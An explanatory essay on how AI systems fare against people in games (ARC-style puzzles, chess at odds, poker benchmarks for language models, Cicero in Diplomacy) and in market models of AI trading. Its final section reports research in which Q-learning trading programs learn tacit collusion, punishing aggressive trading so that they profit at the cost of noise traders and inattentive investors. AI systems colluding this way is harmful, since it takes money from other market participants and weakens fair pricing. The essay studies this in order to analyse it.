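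GPT-6 Astra had a clearer advantage over people in a third setup, where it could write and run code. It built a maze solver for one game and a model of the moving guards, while the human testers had no code interpreter or notepad.

With the adapted setup and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. They came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The model therefore learned these games in fewer actions than typical people do, but this comparison doesn't show how it would do against the best human solvers.

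### Chess with a piece missing

Neither side in chess has hidden information, and strong programs beat every human in an even game. One way to measure their advantage is to give the human a head start, called odds, by removing one of the program's pieces before the first move. The handicap at which the score comes out even shows how much material the program's advantage is worth.

The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has special versions for odds games, which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs on his home computers. The table shows Leela's share of the points, counting draws as half. The knight-odds results come from *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Benjamin's score with one game left comes from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a forum thread that followed the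 event. The other results come from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

| Leela plays without | Human's time | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Classical (slow) | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 7 | 43% |
| A knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
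| A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmaster Liang | 10 | 80% |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 31 | 71% |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 59 | 75% |
| Its queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 minutes, or similar | Mostly international masters | About 300 | Over 86% |
| The same | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 41% |

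The two rook-odds rows show how much time matters. From these scores and the opponents' ratings, Kaufman calculates that Leela without a rook performed like a 2321-rated player in slow games and a 2909-rated player in fast ones. The difference is close to 600 points, which corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1. People always play worse with less time, but the usual estimate of that loss is only about 500 points.

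Leela's performance in the queen-for-knight games was more than 100 points lower with an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute clock. Some of the drop may be due to practice, because most people had already tried the faster games. Xiong, the only player to win the $300 prize for a positive score over 30 games, had a losing record on his first day.

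For slow games, Kaufman estimates that Leela without a rook is an even match for an international master rated about 2400, and that Leela without a knight is an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The rook estimate rests on 31 games played for prize money. The knight estimate is rougher because the Jerusalem event included only two slow games at knight odds, though Benjamin's narrow lead fits that estimate reasonably well.

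Some of these wins depend on moves that would be poor choices in an even game. A perfect opponent with an extra rook would almost certainly win every time, so all of the chess engine Leela's moves are equally bad against such an opponent. Leela has to look for moves that people will answer wrongly. Grandmaster Sadler writes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to give up even more material to do it. This strategy exploits the mistakes people make in general rather than one opponent's habits.

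Those mistakes can be small. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess program Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Weak opposition doesn't explain Leela's results in the fast games, where it outscored some of the best players in the world. Leela also didn't have more time in Jerusalem. It moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once, while each opponent had 90 minutes. However, it can examine far more positions per second than any person.

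### When two advantages depend on each other

Removing an advantage can show that it matters without showing how much of the win it accounts for. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup with no reasoning effort and 98.6% in the adapted setup with maximum effort, a gain of 63.4 points. Raising the effort first adds 27.5 points, and changing the setup then adds 35.9. In the reverse order, the setup adds 61.5 points and effort only 1.9. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the adapted setup lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, which is enough to solve nearly everything and leaves little for extra effort to improve.

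Sight and speed probably interact in a similar way in StarCraft II, because fast actions are more useful to a player who can see every battle at once. Removing the full view would then make speed less valuable too, and a single comparison with and without a camera would attribute that loss to sight.

Another difficulty is that a program trained with the full view may do badly with a camera only because it has never had to choose where to look. Retraining it with a camera removes this problem, but the new program may also choose different strategies, as AlphaStar's agents seem to have done when their action limit changed. Testing the winning Generals.io program in a slower version of the game would involve the same difficulty.

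Piece odds measure the total value of Leela's better play, which is about a knight against a strong grandmaster in a slow game. They don't show how much of that value comes from calculating further ahead and how much from judging positions better.

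## Do general-purpose language models win hidden-information games by reasoning?

The poker program Libratus and the Stratego program Ataraxos each reason well about their own game, but would need new training, and probably a partly new design, to play the other. A general-purpose language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can at least attempt any game described to it in words. Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* argues that good poker play from a model not designed for the game would be a better sign of general intelligence than good play from a purpose-built program.

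### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system is more efficient if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice. Designers can produce high skill at almost any single task by supplying enough of either, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

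By this standard, a poker solver is highly skilled but hardly intelligent, because it can't play another game even when given the rules. A training method that works for several games is more general. AlphaZero's method produced superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, and Sokota and colleagues used theirs for two versions of Stratego. But each game needed its own training run, and the resulting program could not play the others. A single model that plays many games without retraining would be closer to what Chollet meant by intelligence.

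Language models' training text, however, includes poker strategy books, forum discussions and solver analysis, all of which Chollet's definition counts as prior experience. A game invented after a model was trained would be a better test of its reasoning.

### Contests that show only rank

In 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em against one another for five days in an online contest called PokerBattle. Each started with $100,000. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 came first with a profit of $36,691, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and xAI's Grok with $28,796. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire stack. Together, the top three won $99,128, so nearly all of their profit could have come from one very weak player.

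Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* reports that each model played nearly 4,000 hands with a $20 big blind. That works out to a win rate for o3 of about 46 big blinds per 100 hands, nine times what a good professional hopes for but only 4 more than Claude's. If luck mattered as much per hand as it did in Pluribus's match, the standard error would be about 14 big blinds per 100 hands, so the order of the top three means very little. TechRadar thought the best models' judgment came close to that of seasoned players, but no humans played in the games.

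In a separate 2025 test, Silver Bulletin asked o3 to simulate a poker hand with eight players. The model had one player call a $625 raise with an ace and a two against three opponents who had shown strength, and it awarded the pot to the wrong players. Simulating a whole table is harder than playing one seat, and o3 compared the same hands correctly when asked only to do that. Still, a model that makes such mistakes can finish first if its opponents make more of them.

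*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. Ten models played heads-up poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in all. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats and cards, which removes much of the luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, followed by o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1.

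The smaller model GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9 bb/100, which is more than it would have lost by folding every hand. It accounted for about two-thirds of all the chips lost in the contest. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. When the other player opened with a raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, far more than any other model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this frequent re-raising worked mainly because it exploited weaker opponents.

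Rating systems don't solve the problem. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) ranks 17 models on 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, again with GPT-5.2 first. The ratings start at 1,000 and depend only on how the models finish against each other, so they would stay about the same if every model improved equally.

### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

A fixed opponent gives a better measure of strength. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, their near-equilibrium program. The models had no calculators or other tools and no record of earlier hands. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for luck with AIVAT, and those of a few mechanical players for comparison.

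| Player | Win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folds, or checks if that is free | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
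| Chooses actions at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 | 2.2 |

No model beat GTO Wizard AI. Grok 4, which took third place on Kaggle, did about as badly as a player who always folds. Claude Opus 4.5 finished behind Grok 4 on Kaggle but lost far less against GTO Wizard AI. The Kaggle players had half as many chips and could see up to 99 earlier hands, including the opponent's cards. But the most likely reason Grok 4 did worse is that GTO Wizard AI doesn't make the mistakes Grok 4 exploited on Kaggle by playing aggressively.

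GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead of GTO Wizard AI in actual chips, by 29 and 21 big blinds per 100 hands respectively, but both were lucky. PokerBattle's published profits come from slightly fewer hands per model, so they could also reflect luck.

GPT-5.4 also provides the best evidence that reasoning matters. It lost 57.5 bb/100 with the reasoning setting off, when it wrote only a sentence or two of explanation, and 17.8 bb/100 when it reasoned at length before each action. It presumably had the same visible cards and training knowledge in both cases, so the improvement comes from computation during play. That improvement was about 40 bb/100, five times its standard error. More reasoning does not always help, though. GPT-5.3 lost 18.2 bb/100 at the high setting and 16.0 at extra high, a difference well within the margin of error.

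Provost and colleagues tested no human players, so it is harder to say how these models compare with people. The four specialists who faced Libratus lost 14.7 bb/100, close to the 16.0 that GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI. Because Libratus and GTO Wizard AI are different programs, the comparison only weakly suggests that a model can lose steadily to a near-perfect program and still play fairly well by human standards.

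### Misread cards and predictable bets

Some of the losses come from models misreading cards they can see, which in effect leaves them with less information than the rules give them. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Older models made worse mistakes. GPT-4 once misread five public cards that included three fives as five fives.

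The models also randomised too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to the re-raises. The benchmark doesn't count such frequency mistakes, so a best response might win far more than 16 bb/100 from GPT-5.3.

Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, blame the training text. People who write about poker usually explain why an action was right in a memorable hand, and rarely explain that a player should bet a certain hand 30% of the time or how that frequency depends on the other hands the player might hold. A model trained on this text can therefore learn to discuss bluffing fluently without learning how often to bluff.

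Wang and colleagues collected more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver and condensed them into short written rules. Given these rules, language models in eight configurations predicted the solver's action probabilities with 52.6% less error on average. The action they rated most likely matched the solver's 76% of the time, up from 57%. But the procedure uses the solver's answer for each test hand to choose which comparisons to show, without revealing the answer, so part of the improvement may come from well-chosen hints.

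### PokerSkill

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives language models advice written by experienced poker players. Before each decision, an ordinary program classifies the situation using 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns, then shows the model only the advice for that situation.

The program also keeps a budget for each hand, which limits how many rounds it can bet or call in. A pair that uses the highest public card, for example, is usually strong enough to bet in two rounds and call in three, while a middle pair can call in only one or two. Large bets use up the budget faster. The program uses the remaining budget to work out which actions are reasonable, and the language model chooses among them.

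This cut GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI from 132 to 57 mbb/hand. The table gives the results in bb/100, with one standard error after each.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

Most of what PokerSkill adds is knowledge and bookkeeping. The advice comes from experts who learned partly from solvers, the classification prevents misread cards, and the list of reasonable actions excludes many blunders the model might otherwise choose. The program uses only the cards and bets already available to the model, so it adds no hidden information. But the experts did some of the reasoning in advance. In Chollet's terms, they gave the model a lot of prior knowledge, so its better score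 is weak evidence of intelligence.

The model does seem to contribute something, since the rules alone lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands and the rules with GPT-5.5 choosing the action lost 5.7. However, the version without a language model always took the first action on the list, and a simple program that chose at random or in a better order might have closed some of the gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the two contributions. One way would be to test GPT-5.5 with a correct reading of the cards but no strategic advice, then with the advice but no list of allowed actions.

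PokerSkill claims in its subtitle that language models can play "expert-level poker", but the support for this is indirect. All three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, and Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. The tests included no human players, and GTO Wizard AI beat GPT-5.5 at slightly more than the rate a professional aims for against ordinary opponents.

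GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear to be the newest models with published results against GTO Wizard AI. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues still cited GPT-5.3's −16 as the benchmark's best result. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 in its adapted setup, may do much better, so the spring 2026 results are a poor guide to how well language models can play poker now.

### Explanations and actions

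A good explanation does not prove that the reasoning in it produced the action. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, held a ten and a three. The model wrote that the hand was weak and that folding was best, then raised.

GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 explanations from each of five models for consistency with the action taken. The averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 2. The models lost more points for factual errors and for relying on rules of thumb than for inconsistency. For instance, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand when the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

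These models are now old, and consistency is a limited test because a model could choose an action for some other reason, write an explanation to match, and still get a perfect score. GPT-5.4's results with and without reasoning are better evidence because they measure how reasoning changes its play.

Dai and colleagues also trained a model on about 5,000 expert-style explanations and then rewarded it for actions that a solver rated highly. Its explanations came to resemble an expert's, but its play still fell short. It played much better after they trained it to use a solver during the game. In that setup, the solver supplies the strategy and the language model mostly explains it.

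### Learning from earlier hands

Language models might be good at learning an opponent's habits during a match because they can read a record of earlier hands. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested whether such records help. Three models played ten pairs of ten-hand sessions. Both sessions in a pair used the same cards, but the model started one with notes from an earlier tournament and the other with an empty notebook.

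With notes, GPT's result was 115 chips per session higher, Kimi's was 109 lower and Claude's was 43 lower. None of these differences is statistically significant, and 600 hands in total is a tiny sample for no-limit poker. Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT used its notes well while Kimi relied on them too much. Old notes about a particular player would have been hard to apply, because opponents' aliases were fixed only for a session.

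AlphaExploitem clearly benefited from its record of earlier hands, but no result for general-purpose models is as clear. The Kaggle contest gave every model the history of the match, so its results can't show how much the history helped.

The main Poker Arena tournament also shows that a model's rank can depend on the measure used. Over 1,000 hands among seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but ranked fifth on the average of nine measures of poker skill, such as bet sizing and reading opponents. Grok 4 ranked first on that average and second in chips.

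### Poker, chess and Werewolf

If one general ability explained how well language models play games, a model that did well at one game would usually do well at others. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents success in diverse games as a sign of distinct cognitive skills. The Kaggle contest included chess and Werewolf as well as poker. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote, and six of them try to identify the two who are secretly werewolves.

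| Model | Poker (bb/100) | Chess rating (lowest = 0) | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 933 | 3 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 1,009 | did not play |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 773 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 236 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 189 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 1,297 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 0 | did not play |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 1,325 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 632 | 6 |
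| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 525 | 8 |

The models' ranking in poker is almost unrelated to their ranking in chess. The correlation is 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. All three figures are rough because there are so few models. They also don't measure how much all the models have improved together, and a general ability could show up in that shared improvement.

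Gemini 3 Pro came first in both chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, probably largely because it folded so often. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded 44% of its hands, which is too cautious with only two players. GPT-5.2 folded only 8%. A model's bad habit in one game can therefore hide abilities that it shows clearly in another.

The chess results also help separate memory from reasoning. The models played about equally well in the opening, where standard moves are easy to memorise, but the differences between them grew in the middle of the game. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started the games from 20 different openings, the ranking hardly changed. The stronger models must therefore have chosen better moves in positions they were unlikely to have memorised.

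*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) provides a better test of picking up a new game. It introduces a betting game called ROVER Trials, in which each player has a hidden vehicle with its own engine power, grip and favourite terrain. The players bet, learn which of five terrains they will cross, and bet again. The vehicle that travels farther wins the pot. A vehicle goes much farther on its favourite terrain, so one that looks ordinary on average can be nearly unbeatable one time in five.

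In Li and Huang's study, a language model read the rules, proposed features that should matter for strategy and scored all 125 possible vehicles on them. Other software grouped vehicles with similar scores, and a solver computed how to play each group. The resulting strategies were less exploitable than those from ranking vehicles on a single scale, at every number of groups they tested.

The model could not have learned about this game in training, so it must have worked out useful features from the rules, perhaps with help from what it had learned about other betting games. This is roughly the kind of skill acquisition Chollet describes. But the model never played the game, and the solver calculated the betting frequencies, a task that language models do badly in poker.

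### Cicero and Diplomacy

Winning at Diplomacy might depend on talk as well as calculation. Seven players control the armies of European powers. Everyone sees the whole board, but players negotiate in private and write their orders in secret, so each has to guess what the others will do.

In 2022 researchers at Meta presented Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system that joined a language model to a planning program. The planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Most of its opponents did not know they were playing against a machine.

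We can't tell from the score alone whether Cicero won by persuading people or by moving its armies better. In 2024 Wongkamjan and colleagues, in More Victories, Less Cooperation, reported on two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was poor at persuasion and deception, and they concluded that it relied on strategy. Its messages may still have helped, since a player who never replies has trouble finding allies. Researchers could measure the messages' value by having the same planner play some games with only simple, prewritten messages.

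Cicero was also specialized. Its language model was trained on conversations from tens of thousands of human Diplomacy games, and its planner was built only for that game. Its wins are good evidence of a reasoning advantage in tactics, but most of that advantage came from the planner, not the language model.

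## Who pays when an AI profits in a market?

Heads-up poker players must keep posting blinds, so waiting for good odds costs them money. A trader can wait for free, and she can decline to buy a share if she suspects that the seller knows something bad about it. An AI with better information or better reasoning therefore earns nothing until somebody agrees to trade with it. Traders can also learn part of what well-informed people know by watching the price, which moves when those people buy or sell.

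### Why anyone would take the other side

In *Information, trade and common knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They prove, in what is called the no-trade theorem, that he cannot profit from the report if all traders are rational and know this about each other, agree on how to interpret news, and have already made every trade that benefits both sides, such as insuring a farmer against low prices. Any further trade is purely a bet, and the other side's willingness to accept a bet is evidence that it's a bad one to offer.

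The paper's numerical example is easiest to follow as a one-dollar bet on a harvest. Ann wins if the harvest is good, and Bob wins if it is poor. The weather can be one of five types, and Ann and Bob each know only roughly which one has occurred.

| Weather | Chance of this weather and a good harvest | Chance of this weather and a poor harvest | What Ann knows | What Bob knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
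| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the weather is type 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, so to her a good harvest is twice as likely as a poor one. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, so to him a poor harvest is twice as likely as a good one. If they consider only their own information, both accept the bet.

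But Bob would refuse in weather 1, when a good harvest is very likely. If Ann knows the weather is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2. She will probably lose, so she should refuse. For the same reason, Bob should refuse when he knows it is 4 or 5. That leaves only weather 3, when the bet is a coin toss, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

Ann can profit if she reasons this way and Bob doesn't. The bet then goes ahead in weather 3 and 4, and she gains an average of 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 dollars per harvest, although her information is no better than his. If traders agree on what news means, one of them can profit steadily from trading only if somebody on the other side reasons badly or has some other motive to trade.

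### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), conclude that prices can reveal only part of what informed traders know, which leaves those traders enough profit to cover the cost of their research. If prices reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research. But then prices would not reflect any research, and the first person to do some would profit.

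In their model, any trader can pay a fixed cost to learn something about an asset's return. The others see only the price, which also moves with random changes in supply, so they can't tell exactly what the informed traders know. As more people pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to profit from. The number of informed traders settles where paying for information makes people no better or worse off. At that point,

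(uncertainty given only the price) / (uncertainty given the information) = e^(2ac)

where uncertainty means the variance of the return, c is the cost of the information and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If the right side equals 2, people who rely on the price face twice the variance that informed traders do. Halving the cost reduces the ratio to about 1.4. Extra noise in the market doesn't change the ratio, because it attracts enough new informed traders to make the price as informative as before.

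An AI that reads company filings cheaply lowers c, the cost of research. In the model, everyone pays the same cost, so cheaper research makes prices more informative without leaving informed traders better off than uninformed ones. A firm whose AI does the research for less than its competitors pay could keep the difference until the competitors' costs also fall.

### Kyle's formula

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much private information is worth when some people trade for other reasons. In his model, an insider knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Market makers see only the total order, so the noise traders' orders hide the insider's. Competition forces the market makers to set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

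Let τ be the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. In equilibrium, the insider buys σ/τ shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds the expected value, and each share of net buying raises the price by τ/(2σ) dollars. Her average profit is

½ × τ × σ

Suppose τ is $2 and σ is 10,000 shares. The insider then buys 5,000 shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds the expected value, and the price rises by one cent for every 100 shares of net buying. If the expected value is $50 and she knows the true value is $52, she buys 10,000 shares. This raises the price to $51 on average, so she makes $1 a share, or $10,000. If she bought 20,000 shares, the price would rise to $52 and she would make nothing. Her profit is zero when the true value is exactly $50 and grows as the true value gets further from $50. Over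 all possible values, it averages ½ × 2 × 10,000 = $10,000.

The market makers break even on average, so the whole $10,000 comes from the noise traders. *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proves that no other equilibrium exists in this model, and that the noise traders' average loss is the largest that any insider strategy could cause while market makers price the asset this way.

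In Kyle's model, doubling the insider's information advantage, measured by τ, doubles her profit, and so does doubling the amount of noise trading. An AI could therefore earn twice as much without learning anything new if it moved to a market with twice as much uninformed trading. The profit is zero if either the information advantage or the noise trading is zero. Because the model multiplies these two quantities, it makes little sense to attribute 60% of a trading profit to information and 40% to weak opposition. A poker win can be divided this way because its formula adds the amount due to information to the amount due to the opponent's mistakes.

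Calling noise traders "weak opposition" is slightly unfair. Someone who sells shares to pay for a house may know that the buyer is better informed and reasonably accept a small expected loss to get the cash today.

### An AI that learns only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the private information to people instead. Its model leaves the AI with no private signals or market power, to isolate what it can earn by learning from prices.

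In every round, people, AIs and noise traders trade an asset of unknown value, and the price settles where demand equals supply. Each human trader sees a private signal, the true value plus a random error. "Cursed" traders use their own signals correctly but ignore what they could infer from the price about everyone else's. Strategic traders use both their signals and the price, but differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A trader who reasons two steps ahead assumes the other strategic traders reason one step ahead, and so on up to fully rational traders.

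The AIs use Q-learning, a basic form of learning by trial and error. Each AI has a menu of rules for how much to buy or sell at any given price, and keeps a score for each rule. After using a rule, it updates that rule's score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score on the menu)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ sets how much future profits count. If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0, a profit of 30 raises a score from 10 to 12. The AI usually picks rules with high scores but sometimes tries others.

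Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, AIs with different starting points and settings converge on average to the same strategy, that of a rational trader who sees only the price. The researchers call this algorithmic herding.

Every human and AI in the model trades in proportion to the gap between a forecast of the asset's value and the price. Trading costs rise with the square of the amount traded, at a rate set by a number γ. Some algebra then gives a trader's average profit after costs:

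(mean squared error of the price − mean squared error of the trader's forecast) / 2γ

A trader therefore makes money only if her forecast is better than the price. The table shows this for one of the cases that Dou and colleagues illustrate. Of the traders, 30% are cursed humans, 30% are fully rational humans and 40% are AIs. The asset's value and the error in each private signal both have a standard deviation of 1, noise trading has a standard deviation of 0.2, and γ is 1.

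| Trader | Forecast uses | Mean squared error | Average profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational human | Private signal and price | 0.293 | +0.061 |
| AI | Price | 0.414 | 0.000 |
| Cursed human | Private signal | 0.500 | −0.043 |

The price has a mean squared error of 0.414, about the same as the AI's forecast. The AI does better than the cursed traders here but earns almost nothing. Nearly all the money the noise traders lose goes to humans. The cursed traders get a share of it, but they trade so heavily on their own signals that their trading costs exceed that share.

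Fully rational humans earn more than the AI at every level of noise. Whether cursed traders do too depends on whether their signals or the price better predicts the asset's value, and noise trading makes the price a worse predictor. Dou and colleagues prove that cursed traders always earn more than the AI if the standard deviation of noise trading is above ψσᵥ/2γ, where ψ is the human share of traders and σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value. With their parameters, this threshold is 0.6 × 1 / 2 = 0.30.

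The other threshold replaces ψ with the share of cursed traders alone, which gives 0.3 × 1 / 2 = 0.15. If noise trading is below 0.15, cursed traders earn less than the AI when their signals are moderately accurate. They still earn more when their signals are very accurate, because the AI can't infer anything as good from the price. They also earn more when their signals are very poor, because the price then contains hardly any information for the AI to learn.

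Neither theorem covers noise levels between 0.15 and 0.30, but solving the model for these parameters shows that the AI can still beat cursed traders up to about 0.25. At a noise level of 0.2, the AI beats them whenever their signals alone remove between about 15% and 76% of the variance in the asset's value. That is a wide range, although Dou and colleagues call the range in which the AI wins a "narrow window". How often real markets fall inside it depends on how much noise trading they have, which the theory cannot determine.

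The AIs also reduce each other's profits. When they all buy at the same prices, they push the price up to their own forecast and remove the gap they were profiting from. Dou and colleagues prove that each AI's profit falls to zero as the number of AIs grows. In their model, doubling the total number of humans and AIs by adding only AIs cuts each AI's profit to a quarter.

Finally, the AI's skill depends on whom it learned from. It trades better if it trained on prices set by more sophisticated people.

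### What changes if the AI can read

Dou and colleagues conclude that the most sophisticated human traders can always outperform AI. This must be true in their model, because a fully rational human sees the price and a private signal, while the AI sees only the price. The human could always match the AI by ignoring the signal. If the AI had the signals and people saw only prices, the same argument would prove that AI always outperforms humans. The theorem shows that extra information is valuable to a trader who uses it well, but it shows little about people or machines.

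In this model, the AI's simple learning method eventually finds the best strategy available to anyone who sees only the price. A cleverer AI with the same data would therefore earn no more in the long run, but it might find that strategy much sooner, which would matter in a real market that keeps changing.

Simple learning programs can also fail completely. In *Algorithmic Market Making*, Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) found that basic Q-learning programs acting as market makers set prices so extreme that informed traders had no reason to trade. They then tested one program against a simulated human who always quoted the same prices, which were worse for customers than competitive prices. The program never learned to undercut this rival and made no trades.

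Language models can read filings, news and transcripts of earnings calls, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that AIs have no signals of their own. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, in a benchmark by the company Intelligent Alpha that gives models such documents. This doesn't show that ChatGPT could have made money, because prices may already have reflected the same expectations.

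Suppose a single AI that reads documents joins the market in the table, and its reading gives it an estimate of the asset's value with a standard error of 0.8, compared with 1 for each human's signal. If its errors are independent of theirs, the profit formula implies that it earns 0.081 per round, more than the fully rational humans' 0.061. Who earns more then depends on whose extra information is more accurate. People would keep an advantage where the useful facts come from conversations or factory visits and are never written down.

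If many AIs read the same documents, each would probably earn much less. In the model, the errors in people's private signals are independent, so they cancel out in the price. But AIs built on the same language model may misread a filing in the same way, and if they all buy because of that mistake, they raise the price and overpay.

### Profits from holding back

Traders can also profit from market power, which is the ability to influence the price to their advantage. Kyle's insider uses it when she limits her purchases to keep the price from rising too far. Competition makes such restraint difficult. If ten traders all knew the value in the earlier example and each maximised her own profit, together they would trade about 3.2 times as many shares as the single insider. The price would reflect more of what they knew, and their combined profit would fall from $10,000 to about $5,750. If they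 all held back and traded like one insider, they could share the full $10,000, but each would be tempted to trade a little more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market and found that trading algorithms can learn this restraint without communicating. In the simulation, several Q-learning programs know an asset's value and trade repeatedly, with a new asset each round. They trade alongside noise traders and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. Each program sees the current value and the previous round's value and price, but not the other programs' trades.

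When there is little noise trading and many of these inattentive investors, the programs learn to punish each other. If the last price moved only moderately in response to the asset's value, they all trade cautiously. If it moved sharply, which suggests that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively, and everyone's profit falls. The programs learn this threat in training, without anyone programming it. At first, aggressive trading earns a lot against opponents who act at random, but it earns less once all the programs do it. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that caution earns more after a moderate price move, and their caution makes moderate moves more common.

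With more noise, the price is too unreliable to show who traded aggressively, but the programs still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. Aggressive trades have more variable results, so bad luck can cause a large loss. The program then gives the aggressive rule a low score, stops using it and never corrects the score. A lucky win does less lasting harm, because the program keeps using the rule and the score comes back down. Over time, the programs drop aggressive rules that would have been profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and collusion by punishment "artificial intelligence".

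According to the March 2025 version of the paper, programs that collude by punishment profit mainly from the inattentive investors, while those that collude through the learning flaw profit mainly from noise traders. More noise trading reduces the profits from collusion by punishment and increases those from collusion through the flaw.

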